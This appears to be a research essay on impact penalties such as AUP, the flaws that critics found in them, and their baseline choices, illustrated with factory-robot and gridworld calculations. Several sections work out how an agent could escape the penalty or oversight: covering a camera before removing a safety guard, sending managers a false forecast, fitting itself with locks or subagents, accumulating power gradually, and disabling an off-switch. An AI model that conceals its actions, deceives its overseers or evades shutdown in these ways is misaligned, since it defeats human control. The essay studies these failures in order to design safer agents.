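An agent that can't build a subagent may still find one, since people can act on its behalf. Turner ran into this before inventing AUP. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), he calls an agent clingy if it avoids having effects itself and stops other people from having them. He asks at what point an agent no longer counts as having started a forest fire. It might light the fire, persuade someone to light it, incite someone by accident, or set off a long chain of events that ends with someone lighting it. Taken literally, these are all the same, because in each case the fire happens if the agent acts and not otherwise.

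If the designers blame the agent for everything that would not have happened without it, it has a reason to control what people do, because any of their reactions may add to its penalty. Turner's step-by-step comparison removes this incentive, called clinginess, by not counting people's own choices against the agent. But the agent can then escape the penalty by using threats or more direct coercion to make people cause the impact for it, so the comparison is safe only if nobody can be manipulated. Turner could not find a value-free test that distinguishes forcing a person to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which the person decides to break it.

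Krakovna was less sure that an agent held responsible for human reactions would keep people in stasis, since stasis is itself a very large effect. Such an agent might instead avoid influencing people unduly, which would be a good outcome. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to undo the results of its own work. He also saw a problem with judging the agent's responsibility against a world in which it did nothing. People in that world would probably conclude that the design had failed and switch on a different AI, so the baseline would include whatever the replacement did.

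AUP was meant to avoid the dilemma by measuring abilities instead of effects. Once the agent has acted, the stepwise baseline includes people's reactions, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with them. Before it acts, an inaction rollout includes those reactions, so the agent will prefer actions that provoke mild responses. Krakovna considered this a good property because it also keeps the agent from escaping the penalty by acting through long causal chains. Turner agreed insofar as a reasonable person would apply it, but saw that an agent could also restrict people's reactions in advance, most simply through concealment.

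Suppose the robot can speed up its work by taking the safety guard off a press, which is worth 0.05 on its main goal. If an inspector notices, the owners will switch the robot off permanently, and its painting and sorting values will both fall from 5 to 0. With a 10% chance of discovery, a long enough rollout and λ = 1, the scaled penalty is 0.1, so the robot leaves the guard on. If the robot first covers the camera, the chance of discovery falls to 1% and the penalty to 0.01, and removing the guard is worth 0.04 after the penalty.

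The robot has to cover the camera before it removes the guard. While the guard is still on, there is nothing to discover, so covering the camera hardly changes the robot's chance of staying on and adds almost no penalty, unless the cover itself looks suspicious. If the robot had removed the guard first, covering the camera would have raised its chance of staying on from 90% to 99% and added another 0.1 to its penalty. Turner counted the agent's reluctance to provoke a shutdown, which he called an approval incentive, among AUP's strengths. He acknowledged that such an agent would do small bad things only when it was practically sure that nobody would find out. He relied on intent verification to prevent preparations such as covering the camera, but, as with the altered morning report, it fails when the people being deceived would have stopped the robot's work.

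Steering people towards the main goal can incur an even smaller penalty. Suppose the robot is so persuasive that it could get the managers to run the neighbouring line for any purpose, which puts its painting value at 8. It sends them a false forecast of a widget shortage, and they switch the line to widgets. One step later it could still send a correction and persuade them to paint, so its painting value remains 8, the same as after a no-op. The penalty measures changes in ability, and using its existing persuasiveness doesn't change what the robot is able to do.

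A longer rollout helps if the managers do something that is hard to reverse while the robot idles, such as selling the painting machines. But the penalty then depends only on what the managers do, so a robot that truthfully reported a shortage would receive the same penalty as one that invented it.

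## Escaping the penalty by giving up future options

An agent can keep its penalty low without a helper or a gullible manager. The penalty depends on what the agent could do if it took up an auxiliary goal, so the agent can lower it by giving up some of those abilities, including ones it would never have used. Armstrong described this general flaw at the end of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The restriction can be physical, a rule in the agent's program, or just an option that the agent closes off. A subagent is the most precise tool for this, because it can adjust its maker's abilities by exactly the right amount.

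The widget-only lock that the factory robot fitted to the neighbouring line was one such restriction. A rule in the robot's own controller would also work if the robot could not remove it and it allowed only widget programs on that line. The takeover would again leave the painting and sorting values at 5, and the robot would give up only painting and sorting that it never meant to do.

### Paying to have fewer choices

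Armstrong's July 2020 post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* connected this flaw to time inconsistency. It calls an agent time-inconsistent if the agent would give up some reward now to limit its later choices. An ordinary reward maximiser in a fixed environment has no reason to do this, because it can ignore an option it doesn't want. Armstrong's general worry is that agents that do this can lose reward to their environment and get nothing in return.

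People often pay to limit themselves. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2017) traces this to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present, and calls the fines and prohibitions that counter it commitment devices. A smoker who locks the cigarettes away expects to want one tonight. The factory robot's rule instead forbids something the robot would not do anyway. The rule helps the robot only because the penalty counts the forbidden option.

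In Armstrong's example, a robot in a small gridworld earns a main reward of 1.2 the first time it steps on a blue button, eight moves away. The only auxiliary reward is 1, for first stepping on a red button, seven moves away. With γ = 0.9, the robot's attainable utility for the auxiliary goal starts at 0.9⁷, or 0.478. Moving from n moves away from the red button to m moves away incurs a penalty of |γⁿ − γᵐ|, with no scaling and a penalty weight of 1.

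The short route to the blue button passes three squares north of the red one, so the robot's attainable utility for the red button rises to 0.729 and falls back to 0.478. The long route takes 46 moves and leads the robot as far as 30 steps from the red button. Its total penalty is even larger, because the penalty also applies to lost ability.

Suppose the robot, as a free action, blocks itself from moving south for the next 40 turns. The best plan for pressing the red button is then to stand above it, wait for the block to end and take three steps south, arriving on turn 43. The attainable utility drops immediately from 0.478 to 0.011, for a single penalty of 0.468. After that, walking along the short route adds no penalty, because the robot could not press the red button before turn 43 from any position.

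| Plan | Discounted main reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.015 |
| Long route | 0.009 | 0.872 | −0.862 |
| Block south for 40 turns, then short route | 0.517 | 0.468 | 0.049 |

These totals add up the penalties without discounting the later ones, as Armstrong does. Blocking gives the best total, so the robot accepts a penalty of 0.468 to lose the option of going south, which it had no reason to take.

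The post says that blocking beats both routes. Its only added condition is that the main reward must exceed 1/γ times the auxiliary reward for blocking to beat standing still as well. But with a 40-turn block, blocking no longer beats both routes when γ is above about 0.906. At γ = 0.95, the short route scores 0.478 and blocking scores 0.208. Discounting the later penalties also puts the short route ahead of blocking, even at γ = 0.9, because it raises the short route's score to about 0.2.

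The robot needs far fewer than 40 turns. A 12-turn block is enough to keep the whole walk free of further penalties, and the single penalty for the block is then γ⁷ − γ¹⁵, or 0.272 at γ = 0.9, for a score of 0.244. With x = γ⁴, the short route's penalty exceeds this one by γ³(1 − x)²(2 + x), which is positive for every γ below 1, so the 12-turn block always beats the unblocked short route when the penalties are simply added up.

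A smarter robot could avoid the penalty. Suppose it fits itself with a lock that lets it move south only after four turns' notice, and that giving notice takes no time. From the start, it could still reach the red button in seven moves by giving notice, walking the four squares to the point above the button and going down three. From any other point on the short route it would also need seven, because it would have to wait out the notice before going down. Its attainable utility stays at 0.478, so the penalty is zero throughout and it scores 0.517. The robot would give up as much as 0.50 of that reward to obtain the lock.

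A commenter on Armstrong's follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, questioned whether such free actions make sense, since they are not among the actions that the formal environment allows. The objection weakens the 40-turn block, which scores just below zero if setting it up takes one turn. It affects the notice lock much less, since the lock would still score 0.465. Intent verification would forbid a lock that took a turn to fit, because fitting it gets the agent no closer to the blue button than waiting does, but it also forbids many ordinary precautions.

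A temporary restriction can also hide a permanent gain in power from the penalty. Suppose the factory robot's rule against painting and sorting on the neighbouring line lapses after 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, taking over the line then raises the painting value by only about 0.0001, because the better painting is so far in the future. The rule lapses whether or not the robot acts, so the stepwise baseline already includes the change and the penalty is zero at that point. The robot then has the line and the full painting value of 9. With γ = 0.996, the rule would have to last about 1,000 steps to hide 98% of the gain.

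### Why the baseline is not the cause

Armstrong first suspected the stepwise baseline, which resets every turn and so seems a likely source of inconsistency, but the follow-up post concludes that the cause is something else. It writes the penalty as a function of the environment μ, the set A of actions available to the agent, the current state sₜ and the baseline state s′ₜ.

If the penalty does not depend on A, it is an ordinary reward under either a fixed or a stepwise baseline. When the baseline is a fixed course of events, such as the world in which the agent never acted, the penalty assigns a number to each state at each time. When the baseline is stepwise, s′ₜ follows from the previous state, so the penalty assigns a number to each pair of successive states. In both cases, an agent that maximises the reward gains nothing by removing its own options, however often the baseline restarts.

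AUP's penalty depends on A because a Q-value assumes the best plan among all those open to the agent. If the agent removes the best plan, the Q-value changes even though nothing else in the world has. Changing the baseline doesn't remove this dependence. Under the initial inaction baseline, the robot in the button world incurs a penalty at every step it spends closer than seven moves to the red button. These penalties add up to 0.94 along the short route, so without a lock the robot stands still. With the notice lock, it is always exactly seven moves away and collects the full 0.517. An inaction rollout doesn't help either, since the distance is still seven moves after any number of idle turns.

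By contrast, a penalty for standing within four squares of the red button would be the same with or without the lock, so the robot would have no reason to use one.

### Moving the restriction into the world

The formal result suggests that designers could easily avoid the problem by describing the lock as part of the world instead of as a change to the set of actions. The robot would keep the action "south", but in the locked state going south would have the same effect as doing nothing. The set of actions would then never change, so the penalty would depend only on states, and by the argument above the agent would be time-consistent.

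Armstrong points out that this consistency is only nominal, because the two descriptions match almost perfectly and the robot behaves the same way under both. It no longer wants to limit its later choices, but it wants to reach the state where going south has no effect. Maximising a reward is therefore not enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

Rohin Shah reached a similar view when summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter. AUP's reward depends only on the current situation, which normally makes agents time-consistent. That guarantee fails here because the restriction on the agent's actions affects the penalty but isn't part of the formal environment. If the designers include it, they need a variable that records whether the agent's actions are restricted, and the agent's reward will depend on that variable. Shah objects that nobody wants such a reward. This framing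 seems more useful because it doesn't rely on free actions or on the definition of time inconsistency. Real robots can always reach states in which they can do less, for example by throwing away a key.

### Restrictions that people would welcome

One commenter on the July post agreed that this was a key problem in impact measurement but pointed out that designers sometimes want self-restriction. If pursuing the main goal would also make an agent better at the auxiliary goals, the agent will accept a small loss to gain only narrow, specialised power.

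Suppose the factory robot needs screws from a storeroom that also holds the paint. Unlike a key to the screw cabinet, the master key would raise the robot's painting value. A robot that goes to some trouble to get the cabinet key is behaving well, but the feature of the penalty that gives it this incentive also creates the incentive to fit the notice lock.

With the smaller key, the robot can't get to the paint for any purpose. The rule in the robot's controller blocks only painting and sorting, so the robot can still run the neighbouring line for its own goal. The penalty is the same in both cases because the Q-values stay at 5. Forbidding agents to limit themselves would therefore close the loophole but also prevent a useful kind of caution.

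### What an immune design would need

By the follow-up post's argument, the penalty is immune to this loophole if it does not depend on which actions the agent has left. The commenter who questioned free actions proposed meeting this condition directly by having something outside the agent compute the penalty as if the agent were unrestricted. The commenter also noted how this could fail. If the outside system takes any account of the agent's restrictions, the agent can in effect promise to follow whichever plan reaches its goal with the least penalty. A system that relied on this promise would stop counting everything else the agent could do.

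An outside system that ignored every restriction on the robot, including shutdown, would have a worse fault, because disabling the off-switch would no longer count as a gain in ability. To avoid this, the system would have to ignore the limits the robot puts on itself but count the limits people put on it. That requires a way to decide who caused a restriction, and even then the robot could provoke people into imposing a convenient one.

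A penalty on changes in chosen facts about the world, like Armstrong's twenty billion questions, better meets the condition. For example, a robot that locks itself out of painting does not alter who owns the neighbouring line. But such a penalty limits what the agent does, not what it becomes able to do, and someone has to choose the facts. *Low impact agency* repeats Armstrong's argument that physics alone can't determine which facts to choose. An AI might work out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which would shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison.

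In comments on Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Turner expected that any clean solution to catastrophic power-seeking would not need to know which things matter. Self-restriction counts against this expectation, because AUP avoids needing that knowledge by measuring the agent's own options, which the agent can change.

Another approach is to measure what people can achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI should maximise a measure of human power instead of avoiding a penalty based on its own power. A robot that made itself unable to paint would then gain nothing unless this gave people more power, and it would usually give them less. The paper expects other side effects. For example, the AI might strategically manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse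 to be paused. The paper argues that these would happen only when they increased total human power, and it leaves open whether they are undesirable. Its successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), calls for independent attempts to break the approach. One fault it considers is that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of how people behave.

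No proposal so far seems to both limit the agent's power and remove its incentive to restrict itself. When Armstrong raised this flaw with Turner in 2020, Turner largely agreed and wondered whether any design would remove the incentive. A penalty on losses of ability comes closest, since an agent that gives up options increases the penalty, but it doesn't limit gains in power.

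## Small gains that add up

An agent could also gain power in many steps, each with a penalty too small to deter it. Whether this works depends on how the designers scale the penalties and what baseline they compare the agent with.

### Why splitting a gain is not enough

Suppose painting is the only auxiliary goal, and the robot is trying to raise its Q-value for painting from 5 to 9. Suppose also that doing nothing leaves its abilities unchanged, so it can't make up a skipped step later. If it could, doing nothing would only delay the gain by one step, and every penalty below would be smaller.

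Without any scaling, a single jump has a penalty of 4. Eight steps of 0.5 also have a total penalty of 4. If the robot first sells some paint to buy tools, so that its Q-value falls to 4 before it climbs to 9, the total is 1 + 5 = 6. This is the triangle inequality. If V₀ is the value at the start and Vₙ the value after n steps, then

|V₁ − V₀| + |V₂ − V₁| + … + |Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁| ≥ |Vₙ − V₀|

Discounting changes this less than one might expect. With γ = 0.9, the eight small penalties total 2.85 when discounted to the start, instead of 4. But the discounted penalty would be only 1.91 if the robot idled for seven steps and then took the whole gain at once. The reduction comes from delay, which also postpones whatever the robot wanted the ability for.

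Turner's 2018 post used the same inequality to argue that dividing a plan into finer actions can only raise its total penalty. The total can become too large. If a thousand tiny actions alternately raise and lower the painting value by 0.01, the total is 10, although nothing has changed by the end. Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, later reported a tentative new version of the long-term penalty that seemed to give the same total however finely one divides the actions.

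### Dividing by what the agent can already do

The 2019 formula divides each penalty by the sum of the Q-values after a no-op. That sum grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so a gain of the same size has a smaller penalty.

Suppose the robot's Q-value grows 1,024-fold. If this happens in one step, the change is 1,023 times the current value, so the scaled penalty is 1,023. If it happens through ten doublings, each change equals the value just before it, so each step has a scaled penalty of 1.

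| Number of steps | Growth per step | Scaled penalty per step | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024-fold | 1,023 | 1,023λ |
| 2 | 32-fold | 31 | 62λ |
| 10 | 2-fold | 1 | 10λ |
| 697 | 1% | 0.01 | 7λ |

If an agent's growth by a factor G is split into n equal steps, the total penalty is λ × n × (G^(1/n) − 1). As n increases, this falls towards λ times the natural logarithm of G, which is 6.93λ for G = 1,024. Growing another 1,024-fold would add only another 6.93λ.

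A Q-value can't always grow that much. If an auxiliary reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, no Q-value exceeds 10, so a robot whose Q-value starts at 5 can at most double it. The total penalty is then λ if it doubles in one jump and about 0.69λ if it doubles in many small steps. The logarithm matters most for goals with no upper limit, such as the number of cars painted, and for agents that start with almost no ability.

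Even a modest reduction in the penalty can matter, though. The takeover of the neighbouring line had a scaled penalty of 0.7, and any λ above 0.77 made the robot prefer making its widget to taking over. If the robot takes over in ten equal steps, the total penalty falls to 0.545 and the threshold rises to 1.01. λ = 1, which stopped the sudden takeover, therefore no longer stops the gradual one, provided the robot can fit the steps around its other work.

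Designers could instead divide by the robot's Q-value on its first day. The penalties for the ten doublings would then add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 times λ, the same as the penalty for the single jump. But the scale would go out of date. If the factory's owners doubled its capacity, every ordinary action might look twice as large.

Overman and Bayati adjust λ during operation, which guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This would help against gradual growth only if someone recorded the growth as undesirable. If each 1% step looks acceptable, the recorded rate stays at zero and nothing causes λ to rise.

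### Rewards that continue after the penalty

The first factory example counted a single step, but a takeover usually increases the robot's reward for much longer. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step from widgets, or 1 per step once it has the neighbouring line, and each step's work has a scaled penalty of 0.05 either way. The takeover adds a one-time penalty of 0.7λ.

With γ = 0.9, the extra 0.5 per step is worth 5 in total, so λ must be above 7.1 to deter the takeover. Widgets stop being worthwhile at λ = 10, so the designers have only a narrow range to choose from. With γ = 0.996, the extra reward is worth 125 and λ would have to exceed 178, so no value of λ gets the robot to make widgets without taking over the line.

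Steady growth is worse, because the scaled penalty per step stays the same while the reward per step rises. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step and can increase both its income and its painting value by 1% at each step. With γ = 0.99, a constant income is worth 50 and the growing one 5,000. The discounted penalties for growth add up to λ, so λ would have to be above 4,950 to make growth unattractive. With γ = 0.996, income grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and no finite λ is enough if the growth can continue indefinitely. Real growth has limits, but an agent might gain a great deal of power before it reaches them.

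### Growth that is already under way

An agent can also start a process that makes it more powerful without further action. Once the process is running, the baseline of doing nothing already includes all its future growth, so the stepwise penalty for each later step is zero.

The launch itself does incur a penalty, because a Q-value includes future gains that the agent predicts. The penalty applies only once, at the first action, and is based on the discounted value of those gains. Suppose the process raises the rate at which the robot could earn painting reward by 1% per step. With γ = 0.9, the launch increases the Q-value for painting by about 10%, so the penalty is about 0.1λ. About 700 steps later, the robot can paint 1,024 times as fast and has received no further penalty. With γ = 0.99, the Q-value rises 100-fold, so the penalty is 99λ, far more than the 7λ for growing by hand. Auxiliary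 goals with a high discount factor are therefore a real defence here, as long as the agent's model predicts the growth. A gain that it does not predict is never penalised, because the gain is already part of the baseline by the time the agent detects it.

A reader of Krakovna's 2020 post on baselines suggested comparing the outcome with the present state of the world. This would detect growth already under way, because the agent's abilities would differ from their present level at every step, even if it did nothing. Turner replied that he liked the idea and kept returning to it, but that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that is on now and could stay on would incur a huge penalty for letting people switch it off.

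### The accounting in the 2018 version

The 2018 version of AUP has several safeguards against accumulation that the 2019 formula lacks. One is its fixed unit of impact, the penalty for making one paperclip. The agent re-estimates this penalty at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value it has found. As an extra precaution, it could take the smallest value among fifty similar actions.

Suppose, for simplicity, that painting is the only measured goal and its value lies between 0 and 1. If the unit is 0.001 and the budget is 10 units, a total change of 0.01 uses the whole budget. Raising the painting value from 0.50 to 0.60 has a scaled penalty of 10, whether the agent does it in one step or a hundred. The main goal is worth at most 1, so the plan is worse than doing nothing. This limit also deals with the endless stream of reward, because no number of widgets is worth more than 1 over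 an epoch.

Keeping the smallest value stops the unit from growing with the agent, but the unit can still shrink by accident. If the agent once measures the unit at 0.00001, its budget permanently falls to a hundredth of what it was. A commenter expected that using fifty actions as a precaution would leave the agent unable to do anything, and Turner accepted that the design needed loosening.

Another rule is meant to stop the agent from inflating the unit. It gives a prohibitive penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. The same commenter pointed out that this would by default rule out about half of all actions, since almost any action slightly raises or lowers the estimate. Turner called this "a great point". Both faults make the agent less useful rather than more dangerous.

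The unit limits how much the agent's abilities change, rather than how much it gets done. Turner imagined an agent that already has a solar system's worth of computing hardware. He expected its budget to stay roughly the same, but thought it might make several times as many paperclips, because it could use the budget more efficiently.

#### Penalties that stay on the account

A total budget fails if the agent forgets the penalties it has already incurred. In Turner's example, the agent expects that pressing a button will gain it 0.5 on its main goal and incur a penalty of 0.1, for a net gain of 0.4. If the agent is unlucky and the reward doesn't come, it plans again, expects the same net gain from another press, and could go on pressing indefinitely.

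Turner's solution is to subtract past penalties from every plan that involves any action. After four failed presses, past penalties total 0.4, so a fifth press would bring the total to 0.5 and gain nothing. Plans with only no-ops are exempt, so the agent can always stop without a loss.

With a running total, an agent that has accumulated 0.45 in penalties from failed attempts will refuse a harmless task with a reward of 0.4, even if the task adds no penalty. The running total also doesn't limit a process that runs by itself, since the agent can accept the penalty for launching it and then idle.

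#### What happens at the end of an epoch

The account returns to zero at the start of each epoch. Some reset seems necessary, because an agent with a fixed lifetime budget would eventually have to stop working, but resetting also lets power accumulate. With a budget of 0.01 per epoch, the agent could raise its painting value from 0.30 to 0.90 in 60 epochs. That takes two months if an epoch lasts a day, or 6,000 years if it lasts a century, the length Turner suggested.

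The agent has no motive to pursue such a plan as a whole, because it considers only the current epoch and will not use resources to build abilities that help only later. But what it gains for the current epoch can carry over into the next and become part of the baseline, so its power may grow from epoch to epoch without any intention to gain power over the long run. A century-long epoch slows this growth, but long epochs also make the penalties noisy and give the agent a reason to delay harm until the epoch is over. Designers could also begin with a tiny budget and raise it gradually, although each reset would still renew it.

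### Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

The initial inaction baseline measures the total gain directly, so it needs no account of the separate gains. If the robot raises its painting value from 5 to 9 in eight equal steps, the unscaled penalties are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 4, then 4 at every later step while the robot keeps the ability. After 1,024-fold growth, the scaled penalty would be 1,023λ per step, whether the robot got there by doublings or by 1% at a time. Gains from a process that runs by itself are penalized too, because the process would not exist if the robot had never acted.

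The robot can lower these penalties by giving the power back, which is what the designers want. But it can also lower them by undoing good results (ex post offsetting), as when it puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

Suppose a sorting machine is about to seize up and a robot earns a one-off reward of 1 for servicing it. Without the robot, the sorting value would have dropped from 5 to 3 and the painting value would have stayed at 5, so the scaled penalty is 2 ÷ (3 + 5) = 0.25 at every step the machine keeps working. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the robot's discounted total is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 if it leaves the machine running and 1 − 0.075 = 0.925 if it wrecks the machine one step later. Wrecking the machine gives a higher total at any positive λ.

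Under the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs a penalty of 0.25λ once for the service and would incur another for wrecking the machine, so it leaves the machine alone. Because this baseline takes everything the agent has already done as given, it protects good results but also lets small gains accumulate.

### Which properties conflict

Krakovna's 2020 post analyses this conflict in terms of delayed effects. A good baseline should penalise the agent for harm that arrives late and give it no reason to undo its task. As the open door example showed, the stepwise baseline meets only the second requirement.

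Her post adds the example of a car rolling towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The car keeps rolling if the agent does nothing, so under the stepwise baseline the agent gains nothing by braking. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the car never moved and the pedestrian lived, so the agent has a reason to stop.

A third option is to compare with the starting state. In Krakovna's example of a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is whole at the start, so an agent that rescues it has no reason to put it back. But the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post from DeepMind's safety researchers, reports that in a gridworld where a person is about to eat sushi from a belt, the starting-state baseline made agents interfere, both with the attainable-utility penalty and with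 relative reachability. This baseline also does not always prevent an agent from undoing its work. If the sorting machine is already broken on the first day, repairing it is a change from the start, and a penalty on gains gives the robot a reason to break it again.

Krakovna adds a practical requirement, the Markov property, which here means that the agent can calculate the baseline from the previous state without knowing what came before it. Standard reinforcement learning methods rely on this property. The initial inaction baseline lacks it, because the agent must know how many steps have passed.

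| Baseline | Counts accumulated gains | Avoids interference with other people | Gives no reason to undo the task | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes for the vase, no for a machine broken at the start | Yes |
| Initial inaction | Yes | Mostly, but people's reactions to the agent count against it | Only if the main reward depends on the task staying done | No |
| Stepwise inaction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

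Krakovna's remedy for the initial inaction baseline is to reward the robot for every step in which the task stays done. This would also protect the sorting machine, but the reward would have to exceed 0.25λ for each step the machine works.

Krakovna's alternative, restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a reward, seems risky where gains are gradual. A robot that earns a reward for every widget would restart its baseline at every widget, which is close to the stepwise comparison. She proposes it only for tasks with sparse rewards, where restarts are rare.

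To recover the Markov property, designers could compare the agent with one state drawn at random from a simulation in which it does nothing. Or they could calculate a single penalty at the start, by comparing the predicted result of the agent's whole plan with the predicted result of inaction. The single penalty works well against small gains, since 697 steps of 1% produce the same total gain as one enormous jump. But it requires a complete model of the environment, including the effects of everything the agent will do, while an inaction rollout only requires predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

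## Penalising gains in the agent's own goal

The widget-only lock, the machine that caps survival and the subagent that steps aside all keep the agent's measured ability at a side goal level while its ability to earn its main reward rises. In 2020 Turner proposed measuring the agent's ability to earn its main reward instead. He reasoned that an agent gains power to earn more of its own reward, so penalising it for getting better at earning that reward removes its reason to gain power. This version, agent-reward AUP, has no side goals, so designers need only estimate how much main reward the agent could still collect.

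### Four repairs to one formula

Turner reached the final formula in four steps, each fixing a fault in the previous formula. In these formulas, F(a) is the main reward the agent could collect from the next time step on if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards, and F(∅) is the same quantity if it does nothing now. The Q-value for the main reward is R(s, a) + γ × F(a), and V(s) is the highest Q-value available in state s.

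The starting point is the 2019 penalty with a single auxiliary reward, such as survival:

(1) λ × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, ∅)| / Q_aux(s, ∅)

The machine that caps survival defeats this formula, because a strong optimiser can find plans in which surviving and making widgets come apart. Turner therefore put the main reward in the place of the auxiliary one:

(2) λ × |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

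Formula (2) measures only the robot's ability to make widgets. If the measurement is accurate, the robot can't become far better at making widgets without the measurement rising too.

Turner considered an obvious reply to this. The agent maximises R_AUP and not R, so perhaps it could become far better at collecting R_AUP while its ability to collect R stayed flat. But the penalty is never negative, so no plan can earn more R_AUP than R, and the same holds for the best plans:

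V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s) for every state s

If the designers keep V_R low, V_AUP has to stay low as well. Turner noted that V_AUP can still rise until it meets V_R and did not think this mattered much, but it may matter a great deal for a very capable agent. If the robot could take over the factory within a few steps, V_R is very high before the robot has done anything, and V_AUP can rise a long way before reaching it.

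Formula (2) also punishes the robot for doing its job. Suppose it makes a widget, earns 0.5 and changes nothing else. Its Q-value is 0.5 higher than after a no-op, so it incurs a penalty for the widget itself. Turner's second repair leaves out the immediate reward and compares only what lies ahead:

(3) λ × |F(a) − F(∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

The third repair changes the denominator. Turner thought that going from 0.9 to 0.99 of the best possible score is a much bigger gain in power than going from 0.5 to 0.9. An AI might get to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, whereas the last stretch probably involves taking power away from people. Ignoring discounting, formula (3) gives the gain from 0.5 to 0.9 a penalty of 0.8λ and the more dangerous one a penalty of 0.1λ. Turner also drew on the debate about AI boxing, the idea of sealing an AI off from the outside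 world. The lesson he took from it is that even a box barely lowers what a superintelligence could achieve at its best, so absolute changes in its ability will usually be tiny. He therefore divided by how much the agent loses, compared with its best action, if it does nothing:

(4) λ × |F(a) − F(∅)| / (V(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

If the denominator is zero because doing nothing is already optimal, the agent does nothing. With this scale, the two gains in the example each have a penalty of about λ, provided that each was the agent's best option at the time. This removes the wrong ordering, but by Turner's reasoning the second gain should have a much larger penalty than the first.

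Formula (4) still counts decreases, which now makes no sense. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot's only opportunity is a one-off reward of 1 for servicing a machine. If it does the job now, nothing remains to collect and F falls to 0. If it waits, F is 1. The best action is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.99, so the denominator is 0.01 and the penalty for finishing the job is 100λ. Turner also wanted the agent to be free to follow modest plans, which often lower the most it could earn. So the fourth repair counts increases only:

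(5) λ × max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

A single state of the factory shows how the verdicts change. Suppose γ is 0.99 and doing nothing leaves the best future value at 990. Making a widget earns 0.5 and also leaves that value at 990. The last step of a takeover earns nothing but raises the value to 1,000. Running the machines past their limits earns 3 but wears them out, which lowers the value to 980.

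| Formula | Make a widget | Complete the takeover | Wear out the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2) Main reward as auxiliary reward | 0.0005λ | 0.010λ | 0.007λ |
| (3) Immediate reward left out | 0 | 0.010λ | 0.010λ |
| (4) Scaled by the disadvantage of waiting | 0 | 1.01λ | 1.01λ |
| (5) Increases only | 0 | 1.01λ | 0 |

### A ceiling of about λ per step

The penalty of 1.01λ does not depend on the size of the takeover. The best action in this state is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and waiting is worth 0.99 × 990 = 980.1. The denominator is 990 − 980.1 = 9.9, so the penalty is (10 ÷ 9.9)λ ≈ 1.01λ. If every value were a hundred times larger, the numerator would be 1,000, the denominator would be 990 and the penalty would still be 1.01λ.

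When neither the action nor the no-op earns anything at once, formula (5) reduces to this for any action at least as good as waiting:

Penalty = (λ / γ) × (Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)) / (V(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

The last fraction is the share of the available advantage over waiting that the agent takes. It is at most 1, for the best action, so the penalty is normally at most λ/γ. An action that captures half of the advantage has half that penalty. The penalty can be higher if the action gives up reward the agent would have received by waiting. For example, suppose the lines earn the idle robot 9 this turn, and stopping them to install new equipment raises the best future value by 10. The denominator then shrinks to 0.9, and the penalty is about 11λ.

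So the penalty reflects how closely the agent follows its best plan, whatever that plan is. In the factory state, waiting leaves the robot where it was, so the best future value after waiting, 990, equals V(s), the value of the present state. The difference of 10 is only the value of not losing a turn. The robot would get the same penalty for a step towards taking over the world as for a step towards a box of screws, if each was its best plan at the time.

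The penalty does not grow with the value of a takeover, so deterring a more valuable takeover requires a larger λ. Suppose a takeover needs five steps and is worth 1,000 once complete. At the start, the plan is worth 0.99⁵ × 1,000 = 951, and the five penalties add up to 4.95λ after discounting, so λ must exceed 192 for the robot to prefer doing nothing. If the takeover is worth 100,000, λ must exceed 19,200.

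The penalty on ordinary work can be zero or large enough to prevent it, depending on what else the robot could do. Suppose the robot must fetch wire on one step to make a single widget on the next. If the five-step takeover is available, the best future value is 951 whether or not the robot has the wire, so fetching it has no penalty. At λ = 200 this robot makes widgets and leaves the neighbouring line alone, as Turner wanted. Now suppose that no takeover is possible and the widget is the most valuable thing the robot can make. Fetching the wire becomes the best action, so it has a penalty of 1.01λ, while the widget is worth only 0.495 from the starting point. The robot won't work at any λ above 0.49. A designer who doesn't know whether a takeover is possible can't tell whether the robot will make widgets at λ = 200.

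### Tests in Correction and SafeLife

Turner checked the final formula in the Correction gridworld, where the level shuts the agent off before it can reach its goal unless it disables the off-switch. With formula (1), the agent disables the switch and completes the level for any λ up to 1. Disabling the switch does not affect this threshold, because a one-step comparison misses a later shutdown. The only sizeable penalty, about λ, arises at the goal square, since reaching the goal ends the level and reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero. The goal is worth 1, so completing the level yields 1 − λ.

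With formula (5), the agent disables the switch only for λ up to 0.125. Completing the level no longer brings a penalty, but the moves before it, which follow the best plan for the main reward, do. The threshold of 0.125 implies that these penalties total about 8λ.

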